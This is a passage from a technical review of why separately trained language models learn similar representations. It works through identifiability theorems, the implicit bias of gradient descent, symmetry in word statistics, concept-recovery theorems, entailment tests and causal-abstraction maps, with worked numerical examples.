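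Nielsen and colleagues kept only networks with accuracy above 90%. With six classes, 16 of the 20 networks passed at width 16 and all 20 at width 256. With 18 classes, only 10 passed at width 64, and they left out narrower widths because too few networks remained. Dropping the failures probably makes narrow networks look more alike than they are, which would understate the effect of width. However, the wide networks may also have fitted the data better, and the experiment doesn't separate width from quality of fit. The networks were also trained on points in a plane, so the results may not carry over to language.

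Capacity alone doesn't explain why trained models agree. A wider network can represent more solutions, including all the ones that disagree, so width can help only if training is more likely to reach some solutions than others.

### The bias of gradient descent

A penalty on large vectors is a simple example of such a preference. The stretch in the earlier two-dimensional example left all the probabilities unchanged, but it raised the sum of the squared entries of the two embeddings and three token vectors from 12 to 25.5. Training that penalises this sum would avoid the stretched model, even though both models have the same prediction loss.

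For any matrix of logits, the vectors with the smallest total are unique up to a rotation or reflection. This account therefore predicts that a rigid map relates two runs, whereas the identifiability theorem allows any invertible linear map. The comparison of two Pythia models fits this prediction, since a rigid map did almost as well as a general linear one. The support is weak, though, because much of the error remained and the usual training penalty applies to a network's parameters, not directly to its embeddings.

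Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out what this preference implies for language models. They let each distinct context have whatever embedding fits best, gave the vectors at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, and penalised the vectors' squared size. They let the penalty shrink towards zero, so that the loss approached the entropy of the training data. They used the resulting path of solutions as a stand-in for gradient descent, which is known to follow the same path in simpler linear models.

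In this limit, the logits split into a finite part, which sets the probabilities of the tokens that do follow each context, and a part that grows without bound, which pushes the probabilities of all other tokens toward zero. The growing part eventually dominates, so the directions of the embeddings depend only on which tokens ever follow each context, not on how often they do.

Suppose that only "tea" and "coffee" ever follow two contexts, with probabilities of 90% and 10% in the first context and the reverse in the second. Let the second coordinate of each embedding be the log-odds of "tea" against "coffee", and let the first coordinate, r, separate both words from the rest of the vocabulary. The embeddings are then (r, 2.2) and (r, −2.2). Their cosine similarity is 0 when r is 2.2 and 0.98 when r is 22. As r grows, the log-odds stay the same but make up a smaller share of the vector.

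The preference also removes some counterexamples to agreement. The earlier four-token counterexample placed four token vectors in a plane, where swapping two of them was not a linear map. In three dimensions, if each context has one possible next token and the tokens are equally common, the preferred arrangement puts the four vectors at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Swapping two corners is then a reflection, so both models have the same representation up to a linear map. But this arrangement needs nearly as many dimensions as tokens, and language models have far fewer dimensions than that.

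Zhao and colleagues checked the theory on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum, and the angles between its vectors closely matched the theory's prediction. Large language models don't train for long enough on any one text to get this close to the minimum loss.

### Does the semantic structure last?

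Language models clearly group contexts by meaning, but the limit, taken literally, would not produce this grouping. Most long contexts in a corpus have a single next token, so any two with different next tokens would be equally far apart, however similar their meanings.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, looked for the source of this grouping in three artificial languages where each context has exactly one next token. In the simplest, a context contains an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The next token is one of eight labels that combine color and shape, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels themselves marks "red circle" as closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

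Transformers nevertheless learned this similarity. After 30 passes through the 800 examples, the largest model's embeddings were closer together for contexts that shared a colour or a shape. By 10,000 passes, most of this structure had faded and the embeddings had moved towards an arrangement based on the labels alone. Larger models moved further towards the first arrangement early in training and further towards the second later, which fits the idea that capacity helps a network reach whatever training favours. In the other two languages, which had grammars, the semantic structure also peaked early, but traces of it remained at the end of training.

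Both stages could produce agreement between runs. If two models' similarity patterns each have a correlation of 0.95 with the same target, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.8. Identifiability doesn't predict the early stage, when the models are still far from the optimum, or the change from one arrangement to the other.

It is unclear whether semantic structure would fade in a real language model. Training on the artificial languages took thousands of passes over a small dataset, while large models are trained on most of their text once or a few times. Short contexts in real text also recur with several different next tokens, which is another reason training could group those contexts.

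### The statistics of language

The arrangement of some words follows from how often they occur near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied this in word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from counts of nearby pairs. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their overall frequencies, such models learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

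M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

Suppose that each season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance, near the adjacent seasons' names 1.5 times as often as chance, and near the opposite season's name as often as chance. The corresponding entries of M are then 1, 0.4 and 0. Subtracting the mean leaves two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 and one with eigenvalue 0.2. Up to scale, the first two put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

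The circle comes from a symmetry in the counts. They depend only on how far apart two seasons are, so moving every season forward by one does not change them. Karkada and colleagues proved that any such symmetry on a cycle produces waves of this kind. They found the predicted shapes for months and historical years in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models.

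Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. In five of the seven language models they examined, the vectors for celestial objects had the predicted wave patterns on a sphere. They also report a good match for musical chords in the model ChordBERT, but they derived the prediction from the model's own vectors. The match therefore shows that those vectors are symmetric, but not that counts from the music predict them.

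Unlike the identifiability theorem, this account predicts a particular shape, including lengths and angles, and applies to models with different tokenisers, widths and training objectives. But the proofs cover only word embedding models. The shapes also describe only a few strong directions for small families of words, so two models could both put the months on a circle and still disagree about almost everything else.

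### A shared order of learning

Training runs may also agree because they learn the same things first. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) takes a centred table of which tokens ever follow which contexts and splits it into directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The paper shows that, in a simplified model with a squared-error loss and small initial vectors, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its singular value. A direction with 2% of the strength of the first would take 50 times as long to learn. The paper has no such proof for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

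Their small transformer followed the same pattern. Trained on sentences about organisms, it separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data, but learned finer categories, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200. Picozzi found that the data control the timing of learning in other architectures too. When facts in an artificial language depended on deeper statistical evidence, models took more than four times as long to begin learning them.

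If this explanation is right, two training runs stopped at the same point should agree well on strong directions and poorly on weak ones, whereas the identifiability theorem applies equally to every direction. The GPT-2 comparison is consistent with this prediction, since its good scores came from the directions of greatest variation, but few researchers have measured the weak directions separately.

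However, similar early learning doesn't guarantee that models will agree at the end of training. The predictions of the Pythia seeds converged early in training and then diverged. Any account based on early learning has to explain why later training doesn't undo the agreement.

### Changing one cause at a time

Experiments that hold some parts of training fixed and change others are the best way to separate these explanations.

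Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained models with six optimisers (rules that turn gradients into parameter changes). Models of the same size started from the same parameters and trained on the same text in the same order. For any two of the 124-million-parameter models compared, the difference in loss after 2,000 steps was nearly the same on every batch of validation text. Training on text from a different source could break this pattern, so the data had more influence than the optimiser on which batches the models predicted worse.

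If one model's loss were higher than another's by a constant c for every possible next token, its probabilities would all be e^(−c) times the other's. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so c would have to be zero and the distributions would be equal. But the constant gap was measured only on the token that came next, averaged over batches, so two models can show such a gap and still disagree about unlikely tokens. Their hidden states had low similarity across optimisers, though a change of coordinates could account for some of that.

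In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the architecture while keeping the data fixed. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and examined the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. In every model, these vectors had a strong component that repeated every ten numbers. A linear probe could read off the last digit in a transformer (kappa 0.85) and in Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network (kappa 0.78). In an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, the probe did no better than chance.

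A change of coordinates can't explain this difference. Fu and colleagues also measured the ratio of variation between last digits to variation within them, along the direction where it is largest. No invertible linear map can change this maximum, and it was about 100 times smaller in the LSTM. So models of similar size trained on identical text learned number vectors that no such map relates, which means that neither capacity nor the statistics of language is enough to produce agreement. The identifiability theorem doesn't cover these input vectors, but the four explanations are meant to apply to them.

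When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the corpus with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the repeating component remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The component comes from how common each number is, while the probe's ability to read the digits depends on the text around the numbers. The optimiser also affected how well the probe worked.

Picozzi varied the language and the architecture separately, using eight pairs of artificial languages with the same token frequencies and the same entropy. Changing the language changed the distances between models' predictions almost exactly as intended, while changing the architecture hardly affected them. This result concerns the models' outputs, and we should expect it of any accurate predictor. Together with the number experiment, it suggests that the text largely determines what models predict, while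 the architecture and optimiser help determine how their vectors encode those predictions.

### Why an account of training gives a weaker assurance

The linear identifiability theorem doesn't depend on how the models were trained. Its approximate version needs only a small logit distance, which can be estimated from the logits of two finished models. An explanation based on training holds only for the kind of training it describes, so to rely on it we would need to know the optimiser, the data, the penalties and the length of training, which developers often keep private.

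A new training method could also remove the agreement without reducing the models' accuracy, as the choice of loss did in the distillation experiments on bird images. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers on small tasks where a model could use one representation for several related problems. Networks trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, tended to learn separate representations where those trained with plain gradient descent learned a shared one. With a cross-entropy loss, neither optimiser appeared to produce shared representations. These experiments concern sharing between problems within one model, not agreement between models, but they show that the optimiser and loss can change what a network learns.

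Structure that much of the vocabulary supports should survive most changes to a corpus. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between one month and another from their Wikipedia counts, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so the counts for thousands of other words still reflected the order of the months. Structure that depends on a few rare words may not survive such changes, and comparing models trained with one optimiser on one corpus can't show whether it would survive a change in either.

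## Which conclusions about concepts hold for imperfect predictors?

Interpretability researchers want to know whether a direction that tracks a concept in one model has a counterpart in another, and whether that direction reflects anything in the process that produced the text. They rarely need the two models' embeddings to match in every respect. Several theorems answer these questions for ideal predictors. Each relies on a different part of the output distribution, so some still hold with far more prediction error than others.

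### Linear properties that equivalent models share

In many language models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues worked out what this implies for the probabilities. If the diversity condition holds, the two vectors are parallel exactly when some nonzero number β satisfies

log [p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x)] = β log [p(luckiest | x) / p(lucky | x)]

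in every context x. With β = 1, if "easiest" is four times as likely as "easy" in some context, "luckiest" must be four times as likely as "lucky" there. The equation involves only probabilities, so if one model has the parallel vectors, every model with the same distribution has them too. Without the diversity condition, they need only be parallel within the space T, the part of the token differences that affects the logits.

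A similar argument applies to linear probes. Suppose a context x is followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if the embedding of the combined text equals A_q f(x) + a_q for every x, at least in the directions that affect the answer. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then a weighted sum of the coordinates of f(x), plus a constant. A linear probe on f(x) can therefore predict the model's answer before the model processes the question.

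Marconato and colleagues proved that either all models with a given distribution have this property or none do, as long as the relevant directions lie in S and T, the spaces that affect the logits. Within S, the coordinates of f(x) are weighted sums of the log-odds of next tokens. The property therefore amounts to a fixed linear relationship between the log-odds of ordinary next tokens before the question and the log-odds of the answers after it.

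This result explains why equivalent models would share a linear property, but not why any model has one, since the theorem would also hold if none did.

For trained models, the assumption of equal distributions fails. If a second model's log-odds differ from the first's by at most η, the two sides of its equation for "easiest" and "luckiest" can differ by at most (1 + |β|)η. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, if the ratio for the first pair of words is 4, the ratio for the second must be between about 3.3 and 4.9. The vectors may be further from parallel than this suggests, because a mismatch in a direction along which the embeddings barely vary has almost no effect on the log-odds.

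The logit-distance bound limits how much a probe's scores can change in a near-copy of the model. Whether the probe still detects the concept depends on its margin. If it scores English texts +8 and French texts −8, a change of 2 doesn't affect any decisions, but if the scores are +1 and −1, the same change can reverse them. A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee when the probe relies on unlikely tokens, as the distillation experiments on bird images suggest.

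"Easiest" and "luckiest" are implausible in most contexts, and models trained from different seeds disagree most about implausible words. A near-copy could therefore satisfy the equation in contexts where these words might occur and violate it in the rest.

### Recovering the concepts behind the text

The all-or-none result doesn't refer to anything outside the models. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, proved a structural theorem, which connects embeddings to the hidden concepts that generated the text. In their model of text, each concept, such as topic or tense, takes one of finitely many values. Let c stand for a combination of values, one for each concept. The context x and the next token y both depend on c:

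p(x, y) = Σ p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c), where the sum runs over all combinations c.

The concepts may influence one another in any way, but the formula implies that once we know c, also knowing the context doesn't help us predict the next token. For example, "United" makes "States" likely, so c must record that the last word was "United". To describe real text, the hidden variables would have to include many details that people wouldn't ordinarily call concepts.

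The theorem assumes that the model has learned the true distribution and that M + 1 tokens meet the token half of the diversity condition. It then states that

f(x) ≈ A v(x) + b,

where v(x) lists log p(c | x) for every combination c. These are the log-posteriors, the logarithms of how probable each combination is given the context.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any c,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

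Averaging this equation over c, with each combination weighted by p(c | y), and subtracting the same average for a reference token turns the left side into a logit difference. On the right, the first term becomes a weighted sum of log-posteriors, the second becomes constant across contexts, and the third is an error term. Inverting the matrix of token differences then gives f(x), as in the proof of linear identifiability.

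The word "approximate" refers to this error term and has nothing to do with imperfect training. Liu and colleagues assume enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and successful optimisation. They argue that the error vanishes under three conditions:

- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, leaving a probability of only ε for all other combinations.
- Learning which of the M + 1 tokens came next barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. The total variation distance must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
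- Within a given context, replacing one of these tokens with another changes each log-posterior by at most δ, and δ also goes to zero.

### How good is the approximation?

A small example shows how little these conditions can guarantee. The only concept is the language, which is English or French with equal probability. There are two tokens. The first has probability 0.6 in English and 0.4 in French, and the second has the remaining probability.

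If a context makes English 99% likely, the first token has a probability of 0.598, so the token's true log-odds are 0.40. The theorem's formula without the error term gives 0.2 × log(0.99/0.01), or 0.92. When English is 99.9% likely, the true value is still 0.40, but the formula gives 1.38. As English becomes more certain, the log-posterior of French falls without limit, but the token's log-odds never exceed log(0.6/0.4).

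The second and third conditions exclude this example because its tokens are too informative about the language. We can come closer to satisfying them by making the tokens less informative, with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499. In the 99% context, the true log-odds are now 0.0039 and the formula gives 0.0092. The absolute error is now close to zero, but so are the true log-odds, and the formula's result is still too large by a factor of 2.3.

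The problem is general, because if the third condition holds for every combination of concepts, Bayes' rule implies that the log-odds between any two of the M + 1 tokens vary by at most 2δ across contexts. As δ goes to zero, these log-odds stop depending on the context. Liu and colleagues say the condition concerns only the combinations relevant to the context, which would be a weaker requirement, but the error term also averages over irrelevant combinations.

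The linear relationship between the embedding and the log-posterior can also hold closely for the opposite reason, that the tokens nearly reveal the language. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.999 in English and 0.001 in French. In a context that makes English 90% likely, the token's true log-odds and the formula's value are both 2.19. When English is 99% likely, the true log-odds are 4.50 and the formula gives 4.59.

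Even then, recovering the log-posterior of an unlikely concept depends on unlikely tokens. If the true probability of French is 0.001 and a model behaves as if it were 0.0001, the log-posterior is off by 2.3, but this error adds at most 0.0014 nats to the loss in that context.

The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* describes the linear map as invertible, which is usually impossible. The matrix A has M rows and one column for each combination of concepts. With 27 binary concepts, it has about 134 million columns, so many different lists of log-posteriors would give the same embedding.

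### Do successful probes confirm the theorem?

Liu and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data. They generated binary concepts from random causal graphs, scrambled them into binary observations, and trained a model to predict a hidden part of each observation from the rest. A linear classifier then recovered the concepts from the model's representations. The classifier became more accurate as they added observed variables, which make the concepts easier to infer. It also worked for graphs with different numbers of connections.

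Nobody knows the full list of concepts behind real text, so for real language models they tested a consequence of the theorem. They took 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one binary concept, computed the difference between the two representations in each pair, and trained a linear classifier for each concept. The theorem implies that each classifier's weights should align with the difference for its own concept and not with the others. In Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the matrix of inner products between weights and differences was close to the identity, as predicted.

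These results are compatible with the theorem, but they don't test its main claim, because a probe can succeed whenever the two groups lie on opposite sides of a boundary. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a threshold at zero separates English from French perfectly, even though the embedding is far from a linear function of the log-posterior.

The near-identity table also has a simpler explanation. A standard classifier trained to separate two points has weights that point along the difference between them, wherever the points came from. In 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines of around 0.016. Classifiers trained on 27 unrelated pairs of random points would therefore produce nearly the same table. An untrained model would be a good control.

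A stricter test would use an artificial language with known concepts, where researchers can calculate the true log-posteriors. They could check on new contexts whether the embedding is a linear function of the log-posteriors or fits the posteriors better. In the two-token example with weakly informative tokens, the log-odds are close to a linear function of the posterior, not of its logarithm. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show how quickly the linear fit to the log-posteriors worsens as the excess loss rises.

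### Separating individual concepts

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the combinations with individual concepts. In its version of the theorem, the embedding is approximately a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of each concept. For 27 binary concepts, this requires 54 numbers instead of 134 million. However, the theorem requires that the context almost determine every concept, even without the next token.

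Their method is meant to undo the mixture without labels. A linear encoder, followed by a step that limits overfitting, estimates the log-posteriors, and a linear decoder rebuilds the embedding from them. The method exponentiates the estimates and makes the resulting probabilities sparse. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would push most of the log-posteriors themselves towards zero, which is wrong here because a log-posterior of zero means that the concept is certainly present.

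Even if the theorem held exactly, the embeddings alone would not determine the concepts. Many combinations of a mixing matrix and log-posteriors produce the same embeddings, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. Sparsity narrows the choice and, under ideal conditions, can make the solution unique. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, several sparse solutions may fit equally well and some may capture noise.

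They built 12 versions of the method and tested them on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and on a further task with 113 datasets. They report advantages over sparse autoencoders. These results are a reason to use the method, but they don't show that the components are log-posteriors. It would help to know how many components recur when researchers retrain the method with a new seed, since many features of ordinary sparse autoencoders don't recur.

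### A guarantee that allows for prediction error

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, took prediction error into account from the start. The theorem concerns the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Let H be the Hellinger distance between the contexts in which two tokens occur, which is 0 if the tokens occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if their contexts never overlap. Let D be the squared distance between their token vectors. Under regularity conditions,

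√(1 − e^(−cD)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−CD)) + √(ε/p),

where ε is now the prediction error, p is the frequency of the rarer token, and c and C are positive constants that depend on the model. Tokens with nearby vectors must therefore occur in similar contexts, as long as ε is small compared with p.

This requirement is demanding if ε is the excess loss. At Chinchilla's estimated excess loss of 0.16 nats, the error term exceeds 1 for any token with a frequency below 16%, which includes nearly every token. Reducing the error term to 0.1 requires an excess loss of 10⁻⁴ nats for a token that makes up 1% of the text, and 10⁻⁸ nats for one that makes up a millionth of it.

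Equivalent models can have different distances between their token vectors, so the bounds have to allow for these differences. If the constants c and C are far apart, the bounds are loose even for a perfect predictor.

These are worst-case bounds, and real models may do much better. In a simulation, Wang trained a small model only to predict tokens. The distances it learned between 16 groups of related tokens had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between the groups' contexts. Wang also derived a guarantee for linear probes, which adds the error from a limited number of labelled examples to the error inherited from the representation. The inherited error is small only if a linear score can approximate the evidence for each class, so the guarantee doesn't establish that concepts are linear.

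### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that entailment can be determined from a perfect language model's probabilities if the people who wrote the text it models followed certain rules.

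They called these writers Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. A Gricean speaker prefers sentences that tell the listener something new and avoids long or complicated ones. In a given state of the world, the probability of a text is proportional to exp(α × information − cost), where α is a positive number. A sentence that the earlier text entails conveys no new information, so it is as redundant as a sentence that the speaker has just said. Merrill and colleagues concluded that sentence s entails sentence t exactly when

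p(s, t) / p(s, end) = p(t, t) / p(t, end).

Here p(s, t) is the probability that a text starts with s and continues with t, and p(s, end) is the probability that it consists of s alone. Suppose a text is 1,000 times as likely to stop after "I have a cat" as to repeat the sentence. Then it should also be 1,000 times as likely to stop after "I have two cats" as to continue with "I have a cat".

The equation depends on p(t, t), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. This probability is so small that a model can get it badly wrong while barely raising its average KL divergence, so Merrill and colleagues warned that a low average doesn't make the test reliable. Counting sentences in a corpus isn't practical either. They estimated that a test on four-word sentences would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that each extra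 word would multiply this by about 21. Ten-word sentences would need around 10 million corpora of that size.

In an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven statements, the test distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs. Simple models that predicted each statement from the previous two distinguished them more reliably than raw counts did.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. Each pair's score was the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right side. The score should be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for pairs where the second sentence adds something new. It predicted entailment better than chance, but in the wrong direction, because entailed pairs scored higher.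 The expected direction worked better only for some constructions, notably sentences with "and" or "or".

The assumption about speakers seems more likely than prediction error to be the main reason. On the general collections of sentence pairs, models with lower loss did better at the reversed test, and a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters improved at it throughout training. In books, news, reviews and other sources, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the sentences before them. They roughly estimated that the figure for Gricean speakers would be at most about 0.005%. Of the examples they examined, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

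The reversal may occur because people often give reasons before stating the conclusion, which makes an entailed sentence more likely after the sentences that support it. Allowing speakers to repeat themselves in case the listener missed something did not explain the reversal. However, Merrill and colleagues could not rule out systematic errors in the models' probabilities.

According to an erratum to the theorem for ideal predictors, the score can also be zero when the second sentence nearly contradicts the first, so the test can produce false positives even with perfect probabilities.

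A weaker claim from 2022 still holds. Merrill and colleagues proved that a test for entailment must exist if every pair of languages with different entailments differs in the probability of at least one text. That condition is plausible for human writers, but the proof doesn't show how to find the test, and the text that distinguishes two languages could be so rare that no trained model estimates its probability well.

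### What text leaves out

Some limits would remain even with a perfect predictor. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, asked how well any system could recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone. They split the uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning into a part that knowing the situation would resolve and a part that would remain even then.

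The total uncertainty limits how often any decoder can be right. If there are nine possible meanings and the utterance leaves 2 bits of uncertainty on average, a decoder can be right at most about 65% of the time. Neither a better representation nor more training data can raise this limit.

Their definition of the situation includes the earlier conversation, which a language model can often read, so the limit is less severe for a model with a long context. It still applies to anything nobody wrote down. The limit also matters for Concept Component Analysis, which requires the context to almost determine every concept. This requirement may be reasonable for the language a text is written in, but not for a speaker's unstated intention. An ideal predictor's embedding could at best encode how uncertain such an intention is.

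### Sameness under more flexible maps

When a linear map fails to align two models, the claim that they share the same concepts up to a nonlinear map can mean little, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed.

They studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply an invertible map, called an alignment map, to its internal states.
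2. Take the part of the mapped state that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables, and replace it with the same part from the other input.
3. Undo the map, finish the run, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different internal states at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

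In practice, even the last assumption was unnecessary. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". With a flexible nonlinear map, randomly initialised Pythia models appeared to implement an algorithm for this task perfectly. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The results from linear maps matched the model's real performance much more closely.

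The nonlinear maps failed on test sentences containing names absent from the maps' training data. The maps had evidently learned much of the task themselves, using whatever information about the input the network's states preserved.

The proof compares networks with algorithms, but the same problem arises when comparing two networks. If each network gives every context its own vector, pairing the two networks' vectors for each context always defines a map. For any finite set of contexts and at least two dimensions, a smooth, invertible map sends each vector to its partner. This holds for Nielsen and colleagues' counterexamples too, although no continuous map works for their full infinite set of contexts.

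Linear identifiability avoids this problem because a single M × M matrix must work for every context. A more flexible equivalence can still be informative if researchers limit the map's complexity, test it on contexts with new vocabulary, and compare the result with that of an untrained network. Without such limits, the equivalence would hold for good and bad predictors alike.

### How much error does each conclusion tolerate?

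We can compare the conclusions by how much KL divergence it would take to damage each one. If two tokens together have probability m, changing how it is split between them produces a KL divergence of m times the KL divergence between the old and new splits. The table gives an example for each conclusion, ordered from the most KL divergence needed to the least.

| Conclusion | Error that would damage it | Cost in that context |
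|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a concept from the preference between two common tokens | A 70:30 preference becomes 50:50, and no other tokens are possible | 0.08 nats |
| Embeddings encode the log-posterior of an unlikely concept | A concept with probability 0.001 gets 0.0001 | At most 0.0014 nats |
| Differences between word forms are parallel | The log-odds of two equally likely words, which share 1% of the probability, shift by 1 | 0.0012 nats |
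| Probabilities reveal entailment | A repetition with a probability of one in a million gets one in ten million | 0.0000014 nats |

The order of the middle two depends on the examples. If the two word forms together have only a millionth of the probability, as they would in most contexts, the same shift raises the loss by only about 0.0000001 nats, and the conclusion about parallel vectors becomes as fragile as the one about entailment.

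Only the first conclusion holds at realistic levels of error. If every context has a 70:30 preference between two tokens, a model with an average divergence of 0.01 nats from the true distribution can lose that preference in at most 12% of contexts. At Chinchilla's estimated divergence of 0.16 nats, there is no guarantee that a model keeps it in any context. Erasing a 99:1 preference, however, adds 0.64 nats of divergence in each context, so if every context had one, the same model would have to keep it in at least three quarters of them. A concept that changes the probabilities of many common tokens, such as the language of a text, can therefore survive a fair amount of error. For a concept that affects only rare tokens, a low loss gives almost no assurance that the model has kept it.
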